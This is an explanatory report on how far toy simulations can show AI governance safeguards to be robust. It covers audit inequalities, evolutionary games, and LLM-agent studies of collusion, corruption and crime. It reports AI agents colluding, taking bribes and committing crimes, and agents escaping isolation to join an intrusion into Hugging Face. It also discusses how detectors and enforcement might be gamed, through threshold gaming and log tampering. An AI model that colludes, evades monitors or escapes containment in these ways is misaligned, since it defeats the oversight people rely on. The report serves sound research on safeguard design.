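# What toy simulations can establish about the robustness of AI governance mechanisms

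## What is a toy simulation of an AI safeguard?

A toy simulation of an AI safeguard is a simplified model of a rule or device meant to keep AI within limits and of actors who would profit from getting around it. Researchers use the model to work out what happens when the two meet. It may be a page of algebra, a program with 80 imaginary firms, or a market in which chatbots trade. Some researchers conclude from the results that the safeguard would hold up against people or AI systems trying to defeat it.

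An AI safeguard is a governance mechanism, meaning an institutional or technical arrangement intended to keep AI developers, users or systems within set limits. A fine for developers who fail an audit is an institutional mechanism. So is the European Union's requirement that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk evaluate them under standardised protocols. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists this requirement among the reasons test results now carry consequences. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for economies of autonomous AI agents, includes two technical mechanisms. One is a filter that reads each agent's reasoning in real time and, before the agent acts, blocks any reasoning that reaches an unauthorised conclusion. The other is secure enclaves, sealed hardware compartments that run code where outsiders cannot tamper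 with it.

"Toy" is a neutral technical term here. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, define toy models as "highly idealized and extremely simple". Such a model distorts or omits much of what it represents and includes only a few causes, but it still refers to some phenomenon in the world. Their stock example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid, and each moves to an empty square if fewer than about 30 percent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds, the agents have formed single-coloured blocks, although they would have preferred a mixed city. The model leaves out income and education, and the residents of Chicago never started out in random locations. Philosophers dispute whether a model like this can be evidence about Chicago.

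Reutlinger and colleagues point out that simplicity and idealisation are separate matters of degree. Some simulations of AI governance are fairly large. The one by Dave and colleagues contains six AI companies, four types of funder and 51 segments of consumers, yet it idealises as freely as Schelling did, representing an AI system's abilities with six numbers.

### The audit model

We use one small example throughout. A developer is about to release an AI system, and the rules require a safety test first. Skipping the test saves the developer 10 units of money. An inspector comes with probability 0.3, always discovers a skipped test, and imposes a fine of 50. The expected fine is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the average gain from skipping the test is 10 − 15 = −5, compared with 0 for running it. A developer who cares only about expected profit therefore runs the test.

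Write *g* for the gain from skipping, *p* for the probability of inspection, *d* for the detection rate (the chance that an inspection uncovers a skipped test) and *F* for the fine. Skipping is worth *g* − *pdF*, so the developer complies when

*p* × *d* × *F* > *g*.

Each safeguard setting then has a break-even point. With perfect detection and a fine of 50, inspections deter the developer from skipping tests once their probability exceeds 10/50 = 0.2. If the inspection probability is 0.3, the detection rate must exceed two thirds. An inspector who misses half the skipped tests lowers the expected fine to 7.5, so the developer skips them.

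Much of the literature on audits builds on this inequality. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which concerns people who game an automated classifier, an audit deters gaming once its probability times the penalty reaches the gain from gaming. This holds if the people being audited can observe the true probability. Otherwise they act on their own estimate, so a developer who thinks inspectors come one time in ten expects a fine of 5 and skips the test, whatever the real rate. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies an audit game to machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. In this game, the chance of detection depends on how intensively the auditor inspects and how thoroughly the operator has removed the data. Inspection costs the auditor money, and an operator who fails the audit pays the fine and must make a correction that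 leaves the model less useful.

The 0.3 in the audit model is a parameter, a number that one can change. The model also assumes that the inspector keeps to a fixed rate and makes no choices. This is a structural assumption, a decision about what the model contains, such as who can act and in what order. Structural assumptions can matter more than any parameter. If the inspector also weighs costs against rewards, the model becomes the classical inspection game, in which each side settles on a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the resulting inspection rate as gain divided by punishment, which is again 0.2 with the numbers above. The rate of violation depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards, so if legislators double the fine to 100, inspections fall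 to 0.1 and developers skip exactly as many tests as before.

Economists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which builds a similar game between an AI system and its auditor, reviews laboratory experiments on the paradox. Higher penalties do reduce inspection in these experiments, but offenders also respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

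### Four kinds of model

In an evolutionary game, players copy strategies that earn more, so they don't need to calculate as the developer in the audit model does. The population holds a mixture of strategies, and the researcher looks at where the mixture settles. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model a population of AI users interacting with a population of AI creators. A creator earns a benefit *b* whenever a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs *c*, and releasing an unsafe one brings a punishment *v*. Against users who adopt everything, safe creators earn *b* − *c* and unsafe ones *b* − *v*, so safety spreads if the punishment exceeds the cost. Some users also check. A tit-for-tat user adopts at first and stops after a bad experience, so an unsafe creator earns *b* − *v* for only one round. But each check has a cost for the user. Bashir and colleagues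 find that the population ends in one of three conditions: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that nearly everyone adopts, or safe AI in wide use. The third requires that the punishment exceed the cost of safety and that the cost of checking be low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

An agent-based model simulates many separate actors who follow rules and produce an outcome through their interactions. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms over 240 periods. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from generous over-compliance to open violation, keeps a running estimate of how profitable each has been, and sometimes copies a profitable rival. A regulator audits firms and may move the legal limit, while consumers respond to price and perceived risk. The simulation tests whether firms crowd closer to the limit when machine-readable rules make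 it easier to find, and the share of firms just inside the limit does rise, from 0.367 to 0.411. The model's costs and harms were chosen to make this mechanism visible and are not taken from a real industry.

In a rule-based model of this sort, the programmer writes down how each actor decides. In an LLM-agent simulation, the decisions are made by a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) contrasts the two and explains that a language model can interpret a described situation, keep a memory and adapt. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models play pairs of firms that choose how much to produce, in a market where earlier researchers had seen such firms divide up the trade instead of competing. They ran the market with no safeguard, with a written prohibition on collusion, and with a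 public schedule of sanctions, which separate software enforced while keeping a log that nobody could rewrite. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs without a safeguard to 5.6 percent with sanctions, and the written prohibition made no reliable difference.

The fourth kind is the formal proof. A theorem covers every case its assumptions allow, whereas a simulation covers only the cases that were run. Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, imagines a village with two genies, one that seeks the villagers' approval and one that audits each wish for harm before granting it. The theorems give conditions under which the auditing genie displaces the other, under listed assumptions that include villagers being able to tell when a wish has gone wrong and talking to one another. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the algebraic core, but certain limiting steps remain as explicit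 hypotheses. Lewis-Sandy also shows that adopting the auditing genie is not enough to protect the village, because if its audit weighs harms differently from the community, its adoption locks in the resulting damage.

A single simulation can combine these kinds. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) puts language models in an evolutionary game among developers, regulators and users. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, language models plan strategy for companies and regulators, but fixed rules determine the market and the scoring so that the researchers can still trace what caused an outcome.

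### What a robustness claim contains

Someone who concludes from such a model that a safeguard is robust makes a statement with four parts. They are the mechanism; the adversary class, meaning the actors, moves, knowledge and resources that the study allows the attacker; the environment, or range of circumstances; and a measure of harm with a ceiling. The full robustness claim is that the mechanism keeps harm at or below the stated level, by the stated measure, for every adversary in the class and every environment in the range. In symbols, with *M* for the mechanism, *A* for the adversary class, *E* for the environments and *h* for the ceiling:

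for all *a* in *A* and *e* in *E*, harm(*M*, *a*, *e*) ≤ *h*.

In the audit model, *M* is inspection with probability 0.3 and a fine of 50. *A* contains developers who maximise expected profit, know these two numbers, gain at most 10 by skipping the test, and can only test or skip. *E* covers detection rates between 0.7 and 1. Harm is the probability that the developer skips, and *h* is zero. The claim is true because the expected fine in the worst case, 0.3 × 0.7 × 50 = 10.5, exceeds the maximum gain of 10. It would be false if *A* included a developer who gains 12, or if *E* included an inspector who detects only 60 percent of skipped tests. A developer who could conceal a skipped test would belong to a different adversary class.

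Machine-learning theorists state their guarantees in much the same form. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) lets an adversary replace each input with any point in a set assigned to that input, and requires the learner's error under the worst replacement to stay within a small margin of the best achievable. A claim of robustness in this field specifies which replacements it covers. Writers on governance are often less careful, and most often they fail to specify the attacker. This omission matters because an adaptive adversary, one who knows the mechanism and changes strategy to defeat it, is a far harder test than a fixed one.

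The choice of measure can also change whether a safeguard counts as working. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to restrain their AI development and check on each other. A country that breaks the agreement needs time to profit from it, which gives the other a window, initially 12 months, to discover the breach. About 0.032 discoveries a month are enough to make a secret advance no more attractive than cooperation, so the agreement holds if judged by incentives. But at that rate, a country that tried anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent requires, by the same formula, about 0.19 discoveries a month, six times as many. The lower rate is enough for a government that trusts its rival to act on those incentives, but a government that fears a reckless rival needs the higher one.

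### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers on AI governance use "robustness" for two different properties. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call for governance "robust to strategic evasion", they mean that the mechanism should withstand attempts to get around it. This report calls that property resistance. When Bashir and colleagues report "three robust long-run regimes", they are describing a finding of their model, which they examined with finite populations, infinite populations and actors that learn by trial and error. The "robustness checks" in He's paper likewise vary the firms' learning rate, their tendency to imitate and other settings to see whether the pattern persists. This report calls the second property stability, meaning that a model's result survives changes to the model. Philosophers of science study it under the name "robustness analysis".

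A stable result and a robust safeguard can each occur without the other. If the fine in the audit model is 5, the developer skips the test at every inspection rate, even if the inspector comes every time. That result is very stable, but the safeguard has no resistance. With a fine of 50 and an inspection rate of 0.21, the audit barely deters the developer, and it stops doing so if the rate drops to 0.19. The two ideas overlap when a study varies the environment, since a robustness claim already covers a range of environments. But stability also covers the structural assumptions behind that claim, such as the assumption that the inspector makes no choices.

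### Why researchers simulate

The direct way to test whether an audit deters AI developers would be to impose it on some, exempt others and wait. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) contrasts this with research on why students drop out, where universities can compare policies over a few semesters and a failed trial does limited harm. AI rules are too new and the data too scattered for such comparisons, and a bad trial on systems already in use could do much wider damage. Waiting for a safeguard to fail also risks harm. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

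Often the data do not exist. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) simulates the Chinese market for AI training data under rival legal rules because outsiders cannot observe the transactions. Many of the questions also concern what would have happened under a rule that no country adopted. Game theory on paper can handle such questions for two or three players, but as Dave and colleagues note, the mathematics becomes intractable as the actors grow more varied and the feedback between them multiplies. In a simulation, a researcher can rerun the same world with a single rule changed. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) gives this as a main attraction of artificial agents, since a researcher can hold their values, costs and identities fixed and change only the order in which they act or how they communicate.

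Several authors therefore want governments to try AI rules in simulation before adopting them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends this because it does no real-world harm, and values it more for exposing unintended consequences and evasive responses than for prediction. Törnberg proposes experiments in which matched populations of AI agents work under different institutions. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes using language models to compare many policy options at an early stage, provided the simulations support decision-makers and never replace them. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, point out that the computing power behind leading models has doubled every five to ten months, so regulators have to foresee how a rule will affect systems that do not exist yet.

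None of this ensures transfer, meaning that a model's result holds in real use. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a study of AI regulation that combines proofs with simulations, describes its results as "propositions and synthetic illustrations, not empirical findings about deployed systems". Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies with language-model agents, 15 of which relied only on whether the output seemed plausible. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) acknowledge that simulation has a long record in transport, public health and economics, but they want conditions in place before policymakers rely on simulations that use language models. One condition is that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

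## What have simulations of AI governance found?

Most simulations of AI governance find that a safeguard works if cheating leaves the cheater worse off, or if software makes cheating impossible. Rules that nobody enforces do much worse. But the simulated cheaters have very few options. A firm typically chooses whether to comply, and only one of the main studies below lets anyone tamper with the enforcement.

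### Sanctions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a market with two firms and two products. In each round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total supply rises. Each firm is prompted to maximise its long-run profit. The firms cannot communicate, but each sees the prices, quantities, profits and market shares of the last 30 rounds and keeps notes on its strategy. They can still collude if each leaves one product to the other, which gives each a near monopoly on one product. Sanctions cut severe collusion from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent.

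Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure harm by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product. It is 0.5 when the two firms split sales evenly and 1 when one firm has them all. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. They compare both measures with their values in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the non-collusive outcome in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. They then grade each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). A run is severe if, for example, concentration is more than 80 percent above the equilibrium level.

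Three language models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played the firms, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs without a safeguard, 15 with a written prohibition and 15 with sanctions, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The prohibition was a notice in the prompt that banned collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned of possible monitoring. Under the sanctions regime, one program compared public market data with fixed thresholds every round, and another applied the penalties. The first penalty was a warning, followed by fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of the round's profit (at least $200), and then suspension from the market. As in the audit model, the expected sanction must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding to deter collusion.

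| Average per run, or share of runs | No safeguard | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above equilibrium (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

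All six pairings colluded less under sanctions than under either alternative. The written notice lowered the mean tier for the paired Grok models from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for the paired GPT-5 Minis from 2.93 to 3.60.

The threat of sanctions was rarely enough by itself. The software intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, on average for the first time around round five. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Even so, 24.4 percent of runs finished with strong collusion (tier 3 or 4). The experiment therefore supports the claim that sanctions greatly reduce collusion in this market on average, but contradicts any claim that they are robust enough to prevent strong collusion in every run.

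Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the sanction settings in the same market they used to test them. They screened a small set of candidates, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, tried the best ones on a second family of models and then fixed the settings. All the reported results come from new runs made after that, which guards against settings that only looked good by chance during screening. But the settings were still chosen for a market with two firms and two products, and for this measure of harm.

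Two of the detector's four signals, concentration and specialisation, also determine the tier used to score each run. The other two flag firms that change output in step and firms whose outputs stay unusually close together. Each round, the software sent every firm a notice of its status, which in the published examples included the advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that follows this advice lowers its tier even if it doesn't compete harder. For example, if the two firms each made half of the monopoly quantity of both products, prices would be at the monopoly level, but the run would score tier 0 because neither product would be concentrated and neither firm would be specialised.

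Profit is a more independent check, and it fell much less. Excess profit over the study's benchmark fell from 26.6 to 22.1, and total profit fell by 16 percent, while excess concentration fell by more than 60 percent. Fines also caused part of the $13,014 fall in profit. There were 4.7 fines per run, which would total about $950 at the $200 minimum. In one published notice, the firm's latest fine was $1,442. If that were typical, fines would explain about half of the fall, and customers would have gained correspondingly less from the sanctions than the tiers suggest.

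A colluding firm in this market can only choose two quantities. It cannot conceal its output, message the other firm, report false figures or dispute a fine, and the detector always receives the true numbers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list threshold gaming, the obvious next attack, among the tests still to be done. The thresholds leave some room for it. One condition for relief from sanctions is a concentration index of at most 0.65, and a firm with 77 percent of a product's sales meets this condition, since 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.646. The published notices name the monitored categories but give no thresholds, so a firm would have to find the limit by trial and error, which nobody instructed the models to do.

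### Corruption in simulated governments

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) gives its agents much more freedom than firms that can only set quantities and so cannot take bribes. Each agent plays a government institution, such as a treasury or a parliament, with its own objectives and powers, and acts by writing text. Another program, the game master, passes on messages and decides what happens as a result. It adds no corrupt events and stops one agent from forcing another to act.

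The three forms of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, are stylised templates that don't represent any real country. The communist template has 21 agents, with power concentrated in a general secretary, a politburo and a central planner. The socialist template has 23, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The federal template has 28, with separate branches of government, independent agencies and an audit office.

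A separate language model checked 28,112 transcript segments for 14 kinds of abuse. A run counts as a governance failure if at least one segment passes the thresholds for severity and confidence. It counts as core corruption if such a segment falls into one of eight categories, including bribery, embezzlement and nepotism, and as severe core corruption if that segment also scores at least 4 out of 5 for severity. The cells below give the percentage of runs in each class, in that order.

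| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.5 / 75 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 41.7 / 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 100 / 70 / 60 | 70 / 50 / 30 | 90 / 60 / 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 / 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 / 80 | 90 / 70 / 70 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

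Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail everywhere. Their results only partly support this. Changing the government moves the rate of governance failure by up to 57.5 points for GPT-5 Mini and 70 for Claude, while changing the model moves it by at most 47.5. But replacing GPT-5 Mini with Claude in the communist template lowers the rate of core corruption by 65 points, more than any change of government does for either model. The worst form of government also depended on the model, with GPT-5 Mini doing worst in the communist template and Claude in the federal one, which has the most formal checks. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so even these differences are uncertain.

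The 4B model failed in every run under every government, and the 9B model had at least one governance failure in every run. Vedanta and Kumaraguru attribute this to capability, arguing that strong enough models overwhelm weak constraints. But Claude is far more capable than the 4B model and had the lowest rates in two of the three templates, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. Differences in safety training are at least as likely to be the cause.

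The measure is also very sensitive, because a single flagged segment was enough to fail a run, and the 180 runs in the table had roughly 150 segments each. A template with more agents may produce more text and so have more chances to fail, and Vedanta and Kumaraguru acknowledge that transcript length can affect the rates. They compared the judge with human raters on 200 segments. The human majority agreed with 82 percent of the judge's flags, and the judge flagged 74 percent of the segments that the majority considered corrupt. But the rubric's positive examples include "Potential conflicts of interest involving a senior magistrate", which suggests that a segment can count as corrupt when it merely mentions suspected corruption.

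According to the abstract, lightweight safeguards reduce risk in some settings. The appendix has a grid for comparing such safeguards, including a strict anti-corruption charter and a ban on private messages, but every row is marked as not run. The study therefore gives more evidence about which simulated governments go wrong than about what would fix them. Its adversary also differs from the one in the market experiment. These agents could propose almost any abuse they could put into words, but nobody instructed them to be corrupt or to hide corruption, and the transcript recorded everything they did.

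### Evolutionary games

In an evolutionary game, the cheater has few moves, but the researcher can calculate exactly when cheating spreads. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses such a game to examine a safeguard in which journalists investigate AI companies, users read the reports, and companies with a bad reputation lose customers, without any fines or inspectors.

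A creator makes either a safe or an unsafe product. Making a safe product lowers the creator's payoff by 0.2, and each adoption raises it by 0.4. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two news outlets. The careless outlet is free and is right half the time. The careful one is right 90 percent of the time but lowers the user's payoff by 0.05. These values come from one of the paper's examples and give the following average payoffs.

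| User's policy | User, if product is safe | User, if product is unsafe | Creator, if safe | Creator, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Always adopt | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Follow careless outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Follow careful outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The last row shows how the safeguard works. If users follow the careful outlet, a safe creator sells to 90 percent of them and earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16. An unsafe creator sells only to the 10 percent whom the outlet misinforms and earns 0.04. Creators therefore copy the safe ones, and safe creators become more common.

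As more creators make safe products, though, the outlet becomes less useful. A user who adopts everything gains 0.40 from a safe product, compared with 0.31 for a user who pays for news and is sometimes wrongly warned off. Once more than about 88 percent of creators are safe, users gain more by adopting everything, so they stop reading. Creators then earn 0.40 from an unsafe product and 0.20 from a safe one, so they switch to unsafe ones. Users suffer losses and return to the careful outlet, and the cycle starts again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find this cycle both in their equations and in simulations with 100 users and 50 creators.

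The system can also collapse instead of cycling. If most creators are unsafe at the start, users may give up on AI altogether, and then no creator has a reason to pay for safety. The example above cycles when half of the creators start out safe, but collapses when 45 percent do. Using somewhat different costs, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their equations from 1,172,286 starting points, and 38.6 percent ended in collapse. The collapse was not permanent in the simulations with finite populations, where players occasionally try a new strategy at random. Populations consistently recovered after starting with only unsafe creators and users who never adopted AI.

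The payoffs also show how much depends on what creators cannot do. Let *m* be the share of users who follow the careful outlet and *q* its accuracy. A creator does better by being safe when

*m* × (2*q* − 1) × 0.4 > 0.2.

At 90 percent accuracy, this requires that at least 62.5 percent of users follow the careful outlet. At 75 percent accuracy, the left side is at most 0.2, so creators never do better by being safe, even if every user follows the outlet. The model fixes the outlet's accuracy, so creators cannot change it. Real companies can hide test results, threaten critics or advertise heavily, and a company that lowered the outlet's accuracy from 90 to 75 percent in this way would defeat the safeguard. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention biased outlets and conflicting sources as extensions.

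In the model by Bashir and colleagues, users check products themselves instead of relying on the news. Under one strategy, users trust a creator after a certain number of safe rounds in a row and then check only occasionally. A creator could exploit these users by behaving well until checks become rare and then cutting corners, but the model leaves this out because each creator is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The first check therefore exposes an unsafe creator, before any trust has formed. Trust can still do harm in the model, since unsafe creators multiply when many users adopt products without checking them, and Bashir and colleagues warn against trusting AI systems fully.

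Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, make the regulator a player with its own costs. AI firms produce true or false content, users adopt it or ignore it, and the government regulates or does not. Let *y* be the share of users who adopt and *z* the share of regulators who regulate. A truthful firm earns more than a lying one when

*y*(*R* + *L*) + *zF*(1 + *α*) > *C*.

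Here *R* is the revenue from true content that users adopt, *L* the loss of reputation from false content that they adopt, *F* the government's reward for true content, *αF* the fine for false content, and *C* the cost of producing true content. When the regulator chooses to regulate, it always detects all false content.

Li and colleagues tested whether the outcome depends on the starting point. They set the initial shares of truthful firms, adopting users and active regulators at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, which gives 64 starting points. They ran each one with four combinations of reward and fine. With the low fine (*α* = 1), all 64 starting points led to false content, no adopting users and active regulators. With the high fine (*α* = 10), all 64 led to true content, adopting users and active regulators.

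The agreement among the 64 starting points is weaker evidence than it looks, because the payoffs fix the outcome in advance. Regulating brings the government a benefit of 6, saves it a loss of 5 and costs it 9. The government therefore gains at least 2 from regulating whatever anyone else does, so regulation spreads from every starting point. With all regulators active, the high fine and the reward together are worth 11 or 22 to a truthful firm. Truth costs 10, so the firm benefits from it even if no user adopts the content. With the low fine, the fine and reward are worth 2 or 4 and the market adds at most 6, so the total never exceeds the cost of truth. None of the starting points changes the assumption behind the result, which is that the government always gains from regulating. If regulating cost 13 instead of 9, regulators would stop regulating from any of the 64 starting points, and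 false content would win despite the high fine.

Li and colleagues also conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone, but this holds only for some parameter values. Under their own stability conditions, true content can persist without regulation if revenue and reputation together exceed the cost of truth (*R* + *L* > *C*). One of their simulations comes close to this case. When the cost of truth is 10 and revenue and reputation add up to 11, firms tell the truth at every fine tested. As in the other two games, the cheater cannot disguise a violation or influence the inspector.

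### Rules in simulated societies

Other researchers place language models in small societies and let them break rules as they go about daily life. In Emergence World, a simulated town built by Emergence AI, agents could vote, work, steal and set fire to buildings, and nobody enforced the laws. When xAI's Grok model ran the town's ten agents, all of them died within four days. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town on a smaller scale, added enforcement, and did 79 runs with a newer Grok model.

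When a rule-checking program blocked the four criminal actions (punching, intimidation, theft and arson), no crimes took place, although agents kept trying. This is nearly true by definition, since an agent cannot commit a crime that the software does not execute. The result also covers only those four actions, and agents could still insult or mislead one another with permitted messages. In one run where the program allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching.

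Punishment after the fact did much less. In the second of four studies, the towns with sanctions had 267 and 260 crimes over five runs each, compared with 191 in the towns without sanctions. Victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third study, they could report from anywhere. Witness evidence proved 42 percent of reports, while a tamper-proof record of every action proved 92 percent. The towns with the record also had fewer crimes in total (118 against 154). A single agent, Anchor, whose profile includes instructions to create conflict, committed 86 percent of all crimes in that study. Sanctions did not slow it down, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

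The audit inequality gives one reason. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculated that an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was at most a third of 210, or about 69 points, and offenders came out ahead on average even if every report was proven. Anchor's written reasoning suggests another reason. Anchor was supposed to create conflict, and it treated each report as more of that conflict.

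Only the fourth study here includes an attack on the enforcement. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. An honest host prevented all crime. A dishonest host let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log and filed false accusations. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes, none of the 42 complaints against them succeeded, and all 55 false accusations got an innocent agent punished. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. However, the host's three tricks were fixed scripts, and neither the host nor the agents could attack the record or the checking software. The researchers also designed the record system themselves, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

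In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery in GovSim, an existing simulation of common resources, and make their own rules. They propose laws as short computer programs, see a preview of each law's effects, and vote. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs with self-government, compared with 52.5 percent without it, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the fishery could not feed everyone, self-government raised the share only from 0 to 2.5 percent.

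The agents had often drafted laws that would have saved the rest by expelling one member, and then voted them down. Rehm traced much of this to the preview. In a controlled comparison, the same expulsion law won 8 percent of votes when the preview named the victim and 55 percent when the expulsion was delayed until a later crisis, so the preview showed no effects. Nobody in the study set out to deceive the voters, but a proposer could do so by delaying the harmful part of a law so that it doesn't appear in the preview, which is meant to show what the law does.

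The simulated market for AI evaluation by Dave and colleagues is less open-ended than these societies but more open-ended than the two-move games. A company can come up with a plan that no programmer listed, but a plan to game a test succeeds only in ways the fixed scoring rules allow.

### Moves open to the cheater

The table sets each study's main claim beside the moves available to whoever might break the rules.

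| Study | Main claim | Moves open to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Enforced sanctions reduce collusion; a written prohibition does not do so reliably | Choose the output of two products. No messages, concealment or false reports |
| Vedanta and Kumaraguru | The form of government affects corruption more than the model does, unless the model fails everywhere | Propose any abuse in text. No instruction to cheat, and everything is on the transcript |
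| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Good journalism can sustain safe AI, in cycles | Make a safe or an unsafe product. No influence on the news |
| Bashir and colleagues | Safe AI spreads if penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking is cheap | Be safe in every round or unsafe in every round. No betrayal after winning trust |
| Li and colleagues | Truthful content needs rewards, fines, reputation and user demand together | Produce true or false content. Active regulators catch every lie |
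| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Refusing harmful actions works better than punishing them; a shared record withstands a dishonest host | Agents: 39 actions, four of them crimes. Host: three scripted tricks. No attack on the record or the software |
| Rehm | Self-government helps when resources are plentiful and fails when they are too scarce | Overfish, propose laws and vote. No agent has the task of deceiving voters |

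## Can a deliberately simplified model be evidence about the world?

A toy model can be evidence that a safeguard could deter cheating. It is much weaker evidence that the safeguard would resist everyone who tries to defeat it, and ten toy models with the same result are hardly better if they all leave out the same attack. Philosophers of science have argued since 1966 about what simplified models can show. Most of their examples come from ecology and economics, but the arguments apply to AI safeguards with few changes.

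### Agreement among false models

The dispute began in population biology. Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of several evolving species might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Computers could not solve the equations, and nobody could have understood the solution. Biologists therefore had to use models they knew were false, and they needed a way to tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications.

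Levins proposed building several models of the same problem, each with different simplifications but with one biological assumption in common. If they all lead to a similar result, he calls it a "robust theorem", and writes that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". ("Robust" here means that the result is stable across models, not that a mechanism can withstand pressure.) One example is the theorem that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model has two distinct environments, the second has a continuous range of them, and the third adds simple genetics. All three lead to broad niches if conditions vary enough.

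Levins contrasted this with the fragile result that fast-breeding species have smaller populations on average. It follows from the standard equation for population growth, in which a population *x* approaches a ceiling *K* at a speed set by its growth rate *r*. But in that equation, a high *r* also makes the population fall faster when it is above the ceiling, an unintended consequence of how *r* is defined. If predators also remove a fixed proportion *p* of the population, the result can reverse. With a constant ceiling, the population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which is larger for fast breeders.

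Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that treating agreement among models as evidence was confirmation without observation. They argued that if modellers know at least one of their models is true, anything that follows from all the models is also true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, agreement proves nothing. Toy models are all known to be false, so the method fails for them. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that the more serious part of the objection is that nobody has explained how to make sure the models are independent, and models that are not may share the same mistakes.

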